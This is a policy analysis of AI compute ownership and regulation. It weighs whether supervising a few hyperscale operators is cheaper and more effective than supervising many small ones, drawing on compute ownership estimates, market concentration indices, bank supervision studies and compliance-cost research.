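# Why a few large compute operators are easier to regulate than many small ones

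## Who owns frontier compute and what it means to regulate the owners

Compute is the processing power of specialised AI chips, which companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. The most capable models need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and compute on this scale is called frontier compute. The companies that run the data centres housing the chips are called operators. Some operators use the chips themselves, some rent them out, and the biggest do both.

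A few operators hold most of the world's AI chips. Proposals to govern AI through computing power often rely on this concentration, because five companies seem easier to regulate than five hundred. Testing that assumption requires knowing who holds the chips and defining "easier" precisely enough to check the claim against evidence.

### Owning, renting and using compute

A single AI chip can involve several companies. One owns it, another may rent and sublet it, and a third may train a model on it. The best-known developers, the companies that build AI models, mostly rent their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed at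 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
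| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, its parent, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

These arrangements change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic pays xAI, another AI developer, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of its successor. Meta owns a huge stock of chips but also rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and rents it out to its own customers.

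Legal title to a data centre can be unclear, since investors or a property developer may own part of it through a joint venture. It is more useful for a regulator to know who can inspect the machines, lock the building and stop a running job. Epoch AI takes a roughly similar approach to defining ownership. It aims to describe who controls the compute, without applying a strict legal test, and attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the tenant. Its "owners" are therefore close to what a regulator would call operators, though a rule would still have to specify who is responsible for a chip that Microsoft has rented from a neocloud and then rented to someone else.

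### How much the largest operators hold

The five largest operators in the ownership data are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that together they held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google has by far the most, with about a quarter of the total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta has about a tenth.

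Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest, which includes Chinese companies, national laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and dozens of neoclouds (the largest is CoreWeave). It also includes many of the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States support. Those projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies appear to own most of them.

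These figures are estimates, and some rest on limited data. No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI starts with chipmakers' revenue, divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates and remarks on earnings calls, and checks the result against buyers' reported spending. The headline ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before the chips are switched on. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but perhaps 16 million were running. The figures also don't show which country the chips are in, which a regulator needs to know before it can inspect them.

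The 71% also covers more than a regulator of advanced AI would care about, because it counts all AI compute, including the chips that rank Instagram posts and choose advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. No published series gives the hyperscalers' share of frontier compute alone, but the table allows a rough guess. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. SpaceXAI used a tenth of that, mostly on its own chips, and OpenAI ran part of its work at CoreWeave. The hyperscalers' share of these developers' compute was therefore probably below 90%, and it may well have been above 71%.

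The series stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not final when Epoch AI made the calculation. That is a weakness in a market growing this fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace chips less than a year old make up about 70% of the stock. The hyperscalers' share at the end of 2026 therefore depends mostly on who bought chips during 2026. If the five took 60% of the new capacity, their share would fall to about 63%, its level in early 2024. If they took 75%, it would rise to about 74%.

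Nvidia's sales give a partial view of those purchases. In the quarter it reported in August 2026, hyperscalers bought $49 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre sales, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted that other customers would eventually make up roughly half (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the following quarter. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), while sales to everyone else had nearly tripled in a year. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share was about 69% a year earlier.

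The 56% and 71% figures are not directly comparable, because Google and Amazon also install large numbers of their own chips, which Nvidia's accounts don't include, and Nvidia's customer categories may not match the five companies exactly. Still, Nvidia's sales suggest that neoclouds and other buyers are gaining share, and that the rise from 63% to 71% may not continue.

### Two ways to measure concentration

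The 71% figure is a concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few firms. It is easy to grasp, but it treats five equal firms and one giant with four dwarfs as the same thing. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal competitors. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

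Cloud computing is a convenient example because its market shares are public. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same figure for the cloud layer in a comparison of concentration across the AI supply chain. This total is slightly below the true value because it leaves out smaller firms, but Alibaba's 4% and Oracle's 3% would add only 25 points. An index of 1,410 corresponds to about seven equal firms.

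A year later the top of the market was slightly less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports shares of 26%, 19% and 16%, whose squares sum to 1,293.

Cloud revenue is a poor measure of chip ownership. It includes ordinary business computing as well as AI, and it excludes chips that operators keep for their own use. Meta has a tenth of the world's AI compute but no share of cloud revenue, because it has no cloud division. Google ranks third in cloud revenue but first in chips, partly because about half of its machine-learning compute goes to uses other than its cloud business. Cloud revenue can also overstate ownership, as with Anthropic, which has 2% of the market in the 2026 ranking as a seller of cloud services but rents nearly all the hardware behind them. Akimitsu therefore calls cloud revenue a proxy for installed capacity.

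If Google holds 25% and the other four hyperscalers split another 46% evenly, their squared shares sum to a rough HHI of about 1,150 for chip ownership. A less even split would raise the total. This is not far from the cloud HHI, though the firms are partly different.

The HHI helps an antitrust agency judge whether a merger would give a firm power over prices, and the cloud market's HHI is below the threshold for "highly concentrated." The concentration ratio is more useful to a supervisor deciding where to send inspectors, because it shows how much of the world's compute a given number of operators hold.

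### What governments have asked of operators

The main duties regulators have proposed for operators are to report large clusters of chips, check who their customers are, secure their sites, and cut off customers who break the rules. Few of these have become binding law aimed at AI compute.

| Duty | United States, to early 2026 | European Union, to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report them; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Larger data centres must report energy use, but not AI chips |
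| Check customers | The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 | The AI Act places no such duty on operators |
| Secure sites | An export rule of January 2025 set security conditions for some data centres abroad; the Commerce Department announced its repeal that May | The NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents |
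| Cut off violators | The January 2024 proposal would let the Commerce Department restrict foreign customers' accounts | The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, with no matching duty on the operator |

Such a duty can be drawn narrowly, as the cluster rule was. The 2023 order set its interim threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second in a single, tightly networked site, or between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s depending on the type of arithmetic. Only a handful of companies could have crossed it. California nearly imposed a broader duty in 2024. Its bill would have required cluster operators to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut those customers down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

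Customer checks, or know-your-customer duties, have been pursued the longest. The Commerce Department's proposal grew out of orders by both Trump and Biden. Yet *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a winter 2026 essay by Asad Ramzanali in Issues in Science and Technology, still urged federal lawmakers to make such checks compulsory and complained that policymakers had so far failed to regulate the cloud industry at all. The cost of the checks to operators of different sizes is a separate question, and an important one for small firms.

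The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the companies that put models and systems on the market. A developer must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, whoever owns the chips. EU law covers compute operators mainly as critical infrastructure, through cybersecurity rules written for outages and hacking.

American policy on compute has swung with each change of president, so the rules in early 2026 are a weak guide to the rules a year later. No one has yet supervised AI operators, large or small, for long enough to compare the results, so the evidence on whether large operators are easier to regulate has to come largely from other industries.

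### The argument from concentration

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, makes the fullest case for governing AI through hardware. As Akimitsu summarises it, compute is "uniquely governable" because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of an extremely concentrated supply chain. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. A government can stop someone from getting chips, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that has already been published. Chips can also be counted, unlike talent or ideas.

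The concentration in that argument is mainly upstream, among the companies that make AI chips. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of the AI accelerator market at about 86%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, for an HHI of 8,100. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so that step has the maximum HHI of 10,000. Compute operators are far less concentrated, so evidence that the chip supply chain is easy to control does not automatically apply to them.

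Operators have continuing contact with the chips, while chipmakers do not. A manufacturer can refuse a sale, but once it has delivered the hardware, it normally can't see what the buyer does with it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes the companies that supply compute as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with four roles: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules. The duties in the table are almost the same as these roles. An operator already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill, and it can withdraw the service.

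Together, the two papers support the conclusion that a government can learn about nearly all the AI development it is worried about, and interrupt it if necessary, by supervising a few compute operators. Developers of the most capable models need frontier compute, most of them rent it or get it from a parent company, and those few operators supply most of it.

The case for regulating developers through compute operators could fail in several ways. It would weaken if developers could pool chips from many smaller operators for a single training run, or if billing records showed too little about what a customer was doing. Using operators as intermediaries also looks odd where operator and developer are the same company, as at Google, Meta and SpaceX, because the company would be policing itself. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly scoped controls on compute could threaten privacy and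 centralise power. Finally, the argument assumes that a government can make a very large company comply.

Some critics of concentration also want customer checks. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology recommends both know-your-customer rules and making Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell off their cloud businesses. The two aims conflict less than they appear to, because separating Amazon's cloud arm from its shops would leave that arm whole, and a supervisor would have the same number of cloud companies to watch. Splitting the data centres among many owners would increase that number.

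### What "easier" means

A large operator may be easier to regulate in one sense and harder in another. Four tests distinguish these senses.

Supervisory cost is the staff, money and scarce expertise a regulator needs to check a given amount of compute to a given standard. Supervision here means continually checking whether firms follow the rules, not writing them. The comparison has to be per unit of compute, not per company. Inspecting Google will cost more than inspecting a neocloud with a single building, but Google has a quarter of the world's AI chips.

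Coverage is the share of all frontier compute held by operators that are subject to a rule and that a supervisor can check. A rule that applied only to the five hyperscalers would have covered at most 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and less if some of their data centres were in countries where the supervisor had no right of entry.

The compliance rate is the share of duties that operators carry out, and it depends heavily on how one counts. Suppose five large operators hold 71% of compute and all comply, while a hundred small ones share the other 29% and half of them comply. Compliance is then 52% by company but about 85% when weighted by compute. The weighted figure is the better guide where the danger grows with the size of the cluster. In that case, a single lapse at the largest operator could do more harm than the failures of all fifty noncompliant small firms.

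The last test is whether a regulator can impose a sanction that hurts. A fine deters when its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, so a $100 million fine would equal about five hours of its sales. The same fine could bankrupt a small neocloud. Regulators can also impose heavier penalties, such as ordering a company to stop trading, but that threat works only if the company believes the regulator would carry it out. Shutting down a cloud provider would also shut down the banks, hospitals and government offices that run on it.

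## How many firms a supervisor can watch

Whether a fine deters a company depends partly on the chance of being caught, and that chance depends partly on how many companies the regulator has to watch. The number of compute operators therefore affects how well any rule about them works. Economists usually analyse this with a model of deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment.

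### The arithmetic of deterrence

Let g be a firm's gain from breaking a rule, p the chance that the regulator catches it and F the penalty. A firm that cares only about money complies when

g < p × F

The regulator has a yearly budget B, N firms to watch and a cost of c per inspection, so it can afford B/c inspections a year. If it spreads them evenly and every inspection finds whatever is wrong, then

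p ≈ B / (N × c)

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of firms halves the chance of detection unless the budget doubles too.

A regulator with $10 million a year can carry out 20 inspections at $500,000 each. With five operators, it can inspect each one four times a year, and any penalty above $1 million will deter a violation worth $1 million. With 500 operators, the chance that a given operator is inspected in a year falls to 4%, and the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter the same violation.

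Raising the fine costs less than hiring inspectors, but its effect is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. People whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care, because a court can't collect the rest. In the example, the regulator can afford to inspect 20 of the 500 firms each year, so an operator with assets of $15 million faces an expected penalty of at most 4% of that, or $600,000, whatever maximum the law sets. Breaking the rule earns the operator $1 million. The regulator would have to inspect at least 34 firms a year for the expected penalty to exceed that gain.

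A small operator usually also has less to gain from a violation. If splitting a company into a hundred parts divides both the gain and the assets by a hundred, the limit on what each part can pay matters no more than before. The limit matters when a single violation is large compared with the firm, for example when a neocloud with one building rents most of it to a customer it should have turned away. The same contract would be a negligible part of Amazon's business. An operator that bought its chips with borrowed money has even less to lose, because its lenders have a claim on whatever is left.

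Governments can partly solve the problem by requiring insurance, making directors personally liable or threatening to close the firm. Closure is a more believable threat against a small operator, so small firms are easier to deter in that respect, but the regulator still has to catch them breaking the rules.

The model leaves out a good deal. Regulators use tips and past offences to decide where to look, rather than choosing firms at random. Inspectors miss things, perhaps more often in a big, complicated company. Most importantly, c, the cost of an inspection, varies with the size of the firm. If c were exactly proportional to size, splitting five operators into 500 would leave N × c unchanged, and having few firms would give a supervisor no advantage. If every firm needed the same inspection, the split would multiply N × c by 100. The argument for concentration is therefore stronger the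 more slowly c rises with size.

### Evidence from bank supervisors' timesheets

Economists have compared countries to see whether banking systems with few banks are easier to monitor, but the most direct evidence of how much work supervision takes comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its supervisors record how many hours they spend on each bank holding company, which is a parent company of banks.

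Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, analysed these records for about 770 companies with at least $1 billion in assets from 1998 to 2014. The average company received about 1,500 hours of attention a year, roughly three-quarters of a full-time supervisor's time. Companies with more than $10 billion in assets received about three times the average, and smaller ones received about a fifth of the average.

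Comparing hours with results directly would be misleading because supervisors spend more time at banks that worry them. The banks they watch most closely can look the most likely to fail even if the watching helps. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that were unrelated to a bank's condition. Each of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks has its own supervisors, so a bank gets less attention when its neighbours need more. The largest banks in a region get more attention than banks of the same size elsewhere. Simple, healthy banks below $10 billion need an examination only every two years, so their hours drop in the year after one.

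Using these differences, they estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points on average, against a baseline of 5.3%. "Severe stress" means the bank fails or receives one of the two worst ratings on the Fed's five-point scale. At banks that already had one of those ratings, the reduction was about 8 percentage points.

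They also estimated how the cost of supervision rises with size. To hold the risk of trouble at a given level, a bank with 10% more assets needs only about 6% more hours. In economists' terms, the cost has an elasticity of about 0.6 with respect to size:

hours needed ∝ assets^0.6

The elasticity is 0.52 for severe stress, 0.60 for failure and 0.76 for very low profits. An elasticity of 1 would mean no economies of scale, and Eisenbach and colleagues could statistically rule that out for severe stress and failure.

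The estimate accounts for the possibility that supervisors overlook more at complicated firms, because it is based on what happened to the banks rather than on how many visits they received. If supervisors did overlook more, large banks would have got into more trouble for the same amount of attention. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of supervisors working more efficiently at large banks from the effect of large banks being safer, for example because they have a wider spread of loans. Either way, a large bank needs fewer hours of supervision per dollar of assets, so the distinction hardly matters to a bank supervisor. For compute, however, a larger cluster is, if anything, more dangerous, so only the savings from more efficient supervision would carry over.

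### Why large banks still take up so much time

The Fed's supervisory hours rise roughly in proportion to bank size, so it doesn't use these economies of scale to save money. A bank ten times as large needs about four times as many hours for equally intensive supervision, but it gets about ten times as many.

Eisenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to supervisors' priorities. Trouble at a big bank can spread to others, so supervisors act as though it matters more, dollar for dollar, than trouble at small ones. Someone who saw only the hours supervisors spend would wrongly conclude that large banks are no easier to supervise. Similarly, an agency watching five huge compute operators might end up no smaller than one watching hundreds, because it would use the time it saved to examine each one more closely.

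When supervisors spend more of their time on the largest firms, they have less for the others. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Fed expanded its supervisory staff by about half and shifted its effort towards large banks. For banks of a given size and condition, supervisory hours rose by about 90% at those with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by more than 20% at those with less. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the shift. They found that the shift had lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones, making the average bank more likely to get into trouble.

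The explanation is diminishing returns. In their model, doubling one bank's supervisory hours from 300 to 600 improves its condition about as much as doubling another's from 4,500 to 9,000, if both start with the same level of risk. Small banks receive roughly 300 hours on average and large banks roughly 4,500, so doubling the hours for one large bank takes as many extra hours as fifteen small banks receive in total.

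The shift may still have been right, depending on how much more damage a large bank does when it fails. Eisenbach and colleagues take no position on that. A compute regulator would face a similar choice. Neglecting small operators adds little risk if only the largest clusters can train dangerous models, but it matters more if a developer can avoid oversight by renting what it needs from several small operators.

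Closer supervision seems to work at large firms without much harm to their business. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares the largest banks in each Fed region with similar banks in regions that had bigger ones. The largest banks in each region got more supervisory hours and had 15–25% fewer bad loans and steadier earnings, yet they were about as profitable and grew at about the same pace. Hirtle and colleagues concede that these banks might differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as the strength of local competition.

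Hirtle and colleagues' method relies on the fact that how much attention a firm gets depends on which other firms its supervisor oversees. The same would probably be true of compute, so a mid-sized operator might get close scrutiny in a small country and very little in the United States. They also suggest that overseeing many firms has an advantage, because supervisors can learn good practice at one and pass it on to another. A supervisor with only five operators would have little to compare them with.

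Hiring also takes time. During the crisis the Fed became responsible for new institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, just as many existing banks were getting into trouble. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shortage of supervisory time had worsened by more than 50% by 2009 and didn't return to its 2006 level until 2014. They also estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower if the Fed had started 2007 with its 2014 staff.

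No agency is likely to expand as fast as AI compute. Concentration helps because the supervisor already knows Google's systems and managers when the company opens a new data centre, whereas it has to learn those of each new neocloud from scratch.

### Splitting five operators into 500

The bank estimate can give a rough answer to how much more a regulator would have to spend if five equal operators became 500. Suppose the operators hold a total amount of compute A, divided equally among N of them, and that the cost of supervising each one rises with size at an elasticity of 0.6. The total cost is then proportional to

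N × (A/N)^0.6 = A^0.6 × N^0.4

Total compute stays the same while N rises by a factor of 100, so the cost rises by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. This factor would be very different with other elasticities.

| Assumption about the cost of supervising one firm | Elasticity | Total cost for 500 firms, as a multiple of the cost for five |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every firm | 0 | 100 |
| Bank estimate for severe stress | 0.52 | 9.1 |
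| Central bank estimate | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Bank estimate for very low profits | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Proportional to size | 1 | 1 |

If the budget stayed the same, each of the 500 firms would get about 16% of the hours it needed for equally intensive supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues similarly conclude that, without a big increase in supervisory resources, breaking up large banks would make the system considerably riskier.

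For compute, the 6.3 is only an illustration carried over from banks, and different duties would probably belong in different rows of the table. Counting the chips in a building takes about as long whoever owns it, so if the 500 new companies kept the old data centres, the cost of physical inspections would hardly change. Checking how operators identify their customers could take far more work, because five companies have perhaps five systems, while 500 could have 500, each with its own software and compliance staff for the supervisor to get to know. For that duty, the multiple could be much closer to 100. Standard reporting forms, or sales records from Nvidia that show who bought which chips, would reduce the multiple by lowering c.

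A sixfold increase might also be worth paying for. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in the Fed's supervision budget would cost $16 million a year and reduce the expected cost of bank failures by about $270 million. Also increasing the budgets of two other federal bank regulators, whose work the Fed relies on, by 1% would raise the total cost to only $47 million. If the harm is serious enough, a government can afford to supervise a fragmented industry, provided it can find enough people who understand the technology.

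### When the supervisors left

Under the model, compliance collapses if supervision does, even when the rules and penalties stay the same. An American bank regulator unintentionally tested this prediction in 1983.

At the time, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the country's savings and loan associations, lenders that mostly financed homes. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, largely because Dallas had better transport links. Most of its supervisory division, including the chief, quit instead of moving. Of the eleven employees who went to Dallas, nine were clerical or administrative staff and only two were supervisory agents.

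Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. The move was unrelated to the health of local lenders, and federally chartered lenders followed nearly identical rules across the country, so supervision was the main thing that changed. They compared lenders in the five states with lenders elsewhere, before and after the move. Those that lost their supervisors increased their risky property investments by as much as 5 percentage points of total assets relative to the others. The additional risk-taking stopped two years later, after the regulator brought in supervisors and examiners from other parts of the country.

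A regional boom and bust probably does not explain the result, even though Texas and its neighbours depended heavily on oil in the 1980s. Kandrac and Schlusche found no similar pattern among commercial banks, which lent in the same local economies but had a different supervisor. The result was also much the same when they compared the affected lenders only with similar ones in a neighbouring region.

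The later version of the paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also found that the affected lenders grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the government's insurance fund more, partly because the regulator took longer to close lenders that were already insolvent.

The study is strong evidence that supervision matters, though it doesn't compare large firms with small ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to compute either. Many of these lenders had very little capital of their own, and a government fund insured their deposits, so they could gamble largely with other people's money. A compute operator that breaks a rule about customer checks usually gains only what the customer pays. But the study does show, for compute as well, that firms can respond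 quickly when nobody is watching and that a regulator can depend heavily on a few experienced people. If 500 operators shared the supervisors now needed for five, many would get roughly as little supervision as a Texas lender did in 1984.

### Short lists of critical cloud providers

Financial regulators in Europe already supervise some cloud companies directly, and they have kept the list short. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has allowed the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to name technology suppliers that are critical to finance. They began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from ESMA, the securities authority. They named 19 companies, including Amazon Web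 Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the authorities consider how much the financial system depends on a supplier, whether the supplier supports essential activities and how easily customers could replace it. A lead overseer can then demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with fines available in some circumstances.

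Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury first chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, for a total of nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*.

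Both regimes reduce N by supervising suppliers. In the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), chief executive Nikhil Rathi notes that one supplier can serve thousands of firms. Under the new regime, a regulator can ask Amazon about its resilience directly instead of having to learn about it through each bank that uses Amazon. Banks must still check their suppliers, so the regime adds a layer of supervision without replacing the existing one.

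Compute governance would rely on much the same logic, with AI developers in place of banks. The first four companies under Britain's regime are the hyperscalers other than Meta, and together they own about 60% of the world's AI compute. But the regime gives British regulators authority only over the resilience of services for UK finance. They can ask whether a bank's systems would survive a power cut, but it gives them no authority over what a developer is training in the same data centre. DORA's criteria have a similar gap, since an operator that rented its chips only to AI developers wouldn't qualify as critical to finance, however large its clusters.

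Regulators may struggle to use even the authority they have. Risk managers have questioned how much control DORA gives European regulators over American cloud companies, as Clancy and Pielichata report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). The regimes are also too new for anyone to know whether direct oversight has made cloud services more reliable.

DORA may soon reach AI developers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, according to Business Quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list so far.

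### Staff for a compute supervisor

A government that wanted to supervise compute operators because of what customers do with the chips would need another agency. The nearest candidates are the EU AI Office and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models and also promotes the use of AI in Europe. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips and handles export licences for many other products. Both agencies could therefore send only some of their staff to data centres.

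The Fed's timesheets give a rough sense of how many supervisors regulators would need. If five operators each received as much attention as the average large bank, supervising them would take about 22,500 hours a year, or about 12 full-time supervisors. Supervising 500 operators, each with as much attention as the average smaller bank, would take about 150,000 hours, or about 79 supervisors. Both estimates are probably low because the hours leave out training and administration. The first is probably especially low because Google is a far larger business than a typical bank with just over $10 billion in assets.

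An existing agency might find a dozen specialists by reassigning people, but 80 would require a new department. The smaller team would be fragile, though, because the companies it supervised could hire away several members at once. Bank regulators already have this problem. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, cited by Eisenbach and colleagues, found that the net flow of staff from US banking regulators to private employers rises during economic booms.

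## Why large firms can comply more cheaply

A large bank needs fewer hours of supervision per dollar of assets than a small one, and firms' own compliance work has similar economies of scale. An operator that has to check its customers needs software, written procedures and staff who understand the law. Much of this costs the same for twenty customers as for twenty thousand. Large operators can therefore comply more cheaply for their size, but the evidence that they comply better is much weaker.

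### Fixed and variable costs

A simple model splits the yearly cost of compliance, C, into a fixed part, F, and a part that grows with output, q:

C = F + v × q

Dividing by output gives the cost per unit:

C/q = F/q + v

For a compute operator, q can be the number of chips. Suppose a compliance programme costs $5 million a year plus $5 per chip. An operator with 1,000,000 chips pays $10 per chip, while one with 2,000 chips pays $2,505, almost all of it to cover the fixed cost. If each chip earns $2 an hour all year, or about $17,500, the programme costs the large operator 0.06% of its revenue and the small one 14%.

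That comparison exaggerates the small operator's disadvantage, because the operator would probably not buy the same programme. With only a few dozen customers, it could have an employee check them by hand. Suppose this costs $100,000 a year plus $50 per chip.

| Programme | Cost per chip with 1,000,000 chips | Cost per chip with 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Automated: $5 million plus $5 per chip | $10 | $2,505 |
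| Manual: $100,000 plus $50 per chip | $50.10 | $100 |

If each operator chooses the cheaper programme, the small one pays ten times as much per chip as the large one, instead of 250 times. The automated programme becomes cheaper above about 109,000 chips. A rule that prescribes particular software or an expensive outside audit removes the manual option, so how regulators write a duty can matter as much to a small operator as the duty itself.

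Compliance costs also affect deterrence, because a firm that ignores a rule saves the cost of following it. Suppose a regulator catches one violator in ten and sets fines in proportion to revenue. To make compliance worthwhile, the fine must exceed about 0.6% of yearly revenue for the large operator and 5.7% for the small one.

### Compliance work in American payrolls

The model predicts that compliance takes a steadily smaller share of spending as firms grow. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested this with wage data and found a more complicated pattern.

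Trebbi and colleagues began with a database of 19,636 tasks that workers in different occupations perform, and identified 829 that involve regulation. From these they estimated how much of each occupation's work goes into compliance. Even for compliance officers, the estimate is only 34%. They then applied these percentages to pay data from a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, covering 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance, or 3.33% under a broader definition that included tax work.

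This share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then falls. At that peak, it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest firms still spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest. The pattern is clear in finance, retail and other services but weaker in manufacturing and utilities. Trebbi and Zhang report the same 47% and 18% gaps in the later version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

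Fixed costs help explain why the share falls above 500 employees. Larger firms give more of their compliance work to specialists, whose share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. A specialist's salary is a fixed cost, and a small firm doesn't have enough compliance work to keep a specialist busy.

The share could be low at the smallest firms because many rules exempt them, or because they ignore the rules that do apply, since inspectors rarely visit. To separate these explanations, Trebbi and colleagues looked at which compliance tasks grew when agencies issued more demanding rules and which grew when agencies hired more regulatory staff. Tasks linked to the rules themselves accounted for about 97% of the difference between the smallest firms and those at the peak, so lighter enforcement seemed to matter little. The split is approximate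 because about a third of the tasks fitted neither group clearly and counted half towards each.

By headcount, the bigger neoclouds are near the size at which compliance takes the largest share of wages. CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus, but it ran more than 250,000 chips, so it could spend a large share of its wages on compliance and still pay little per chip. An operator just above the cut-off for an exemption is worse off because it bears the full fixed cost and has few chips to spread it over. Trebbi and colleagues also didn't separately measure one-off setup costs, which are hardest on new companies, and many neoclouds are new.

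The smallest firms' compliance costs look low largely because lawmakers have exempted them. A rule with no exemptions would probably cost them the most relative to their size. The US government proposed such a rule for cloud companies in 2024.

### The American proposal for customer checks

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to have a written programme for identifying its customers. Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own or control them, keep records and certify their programme each year. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. These duties would also apply to resellers, which buy computing capacity and sell it to others.

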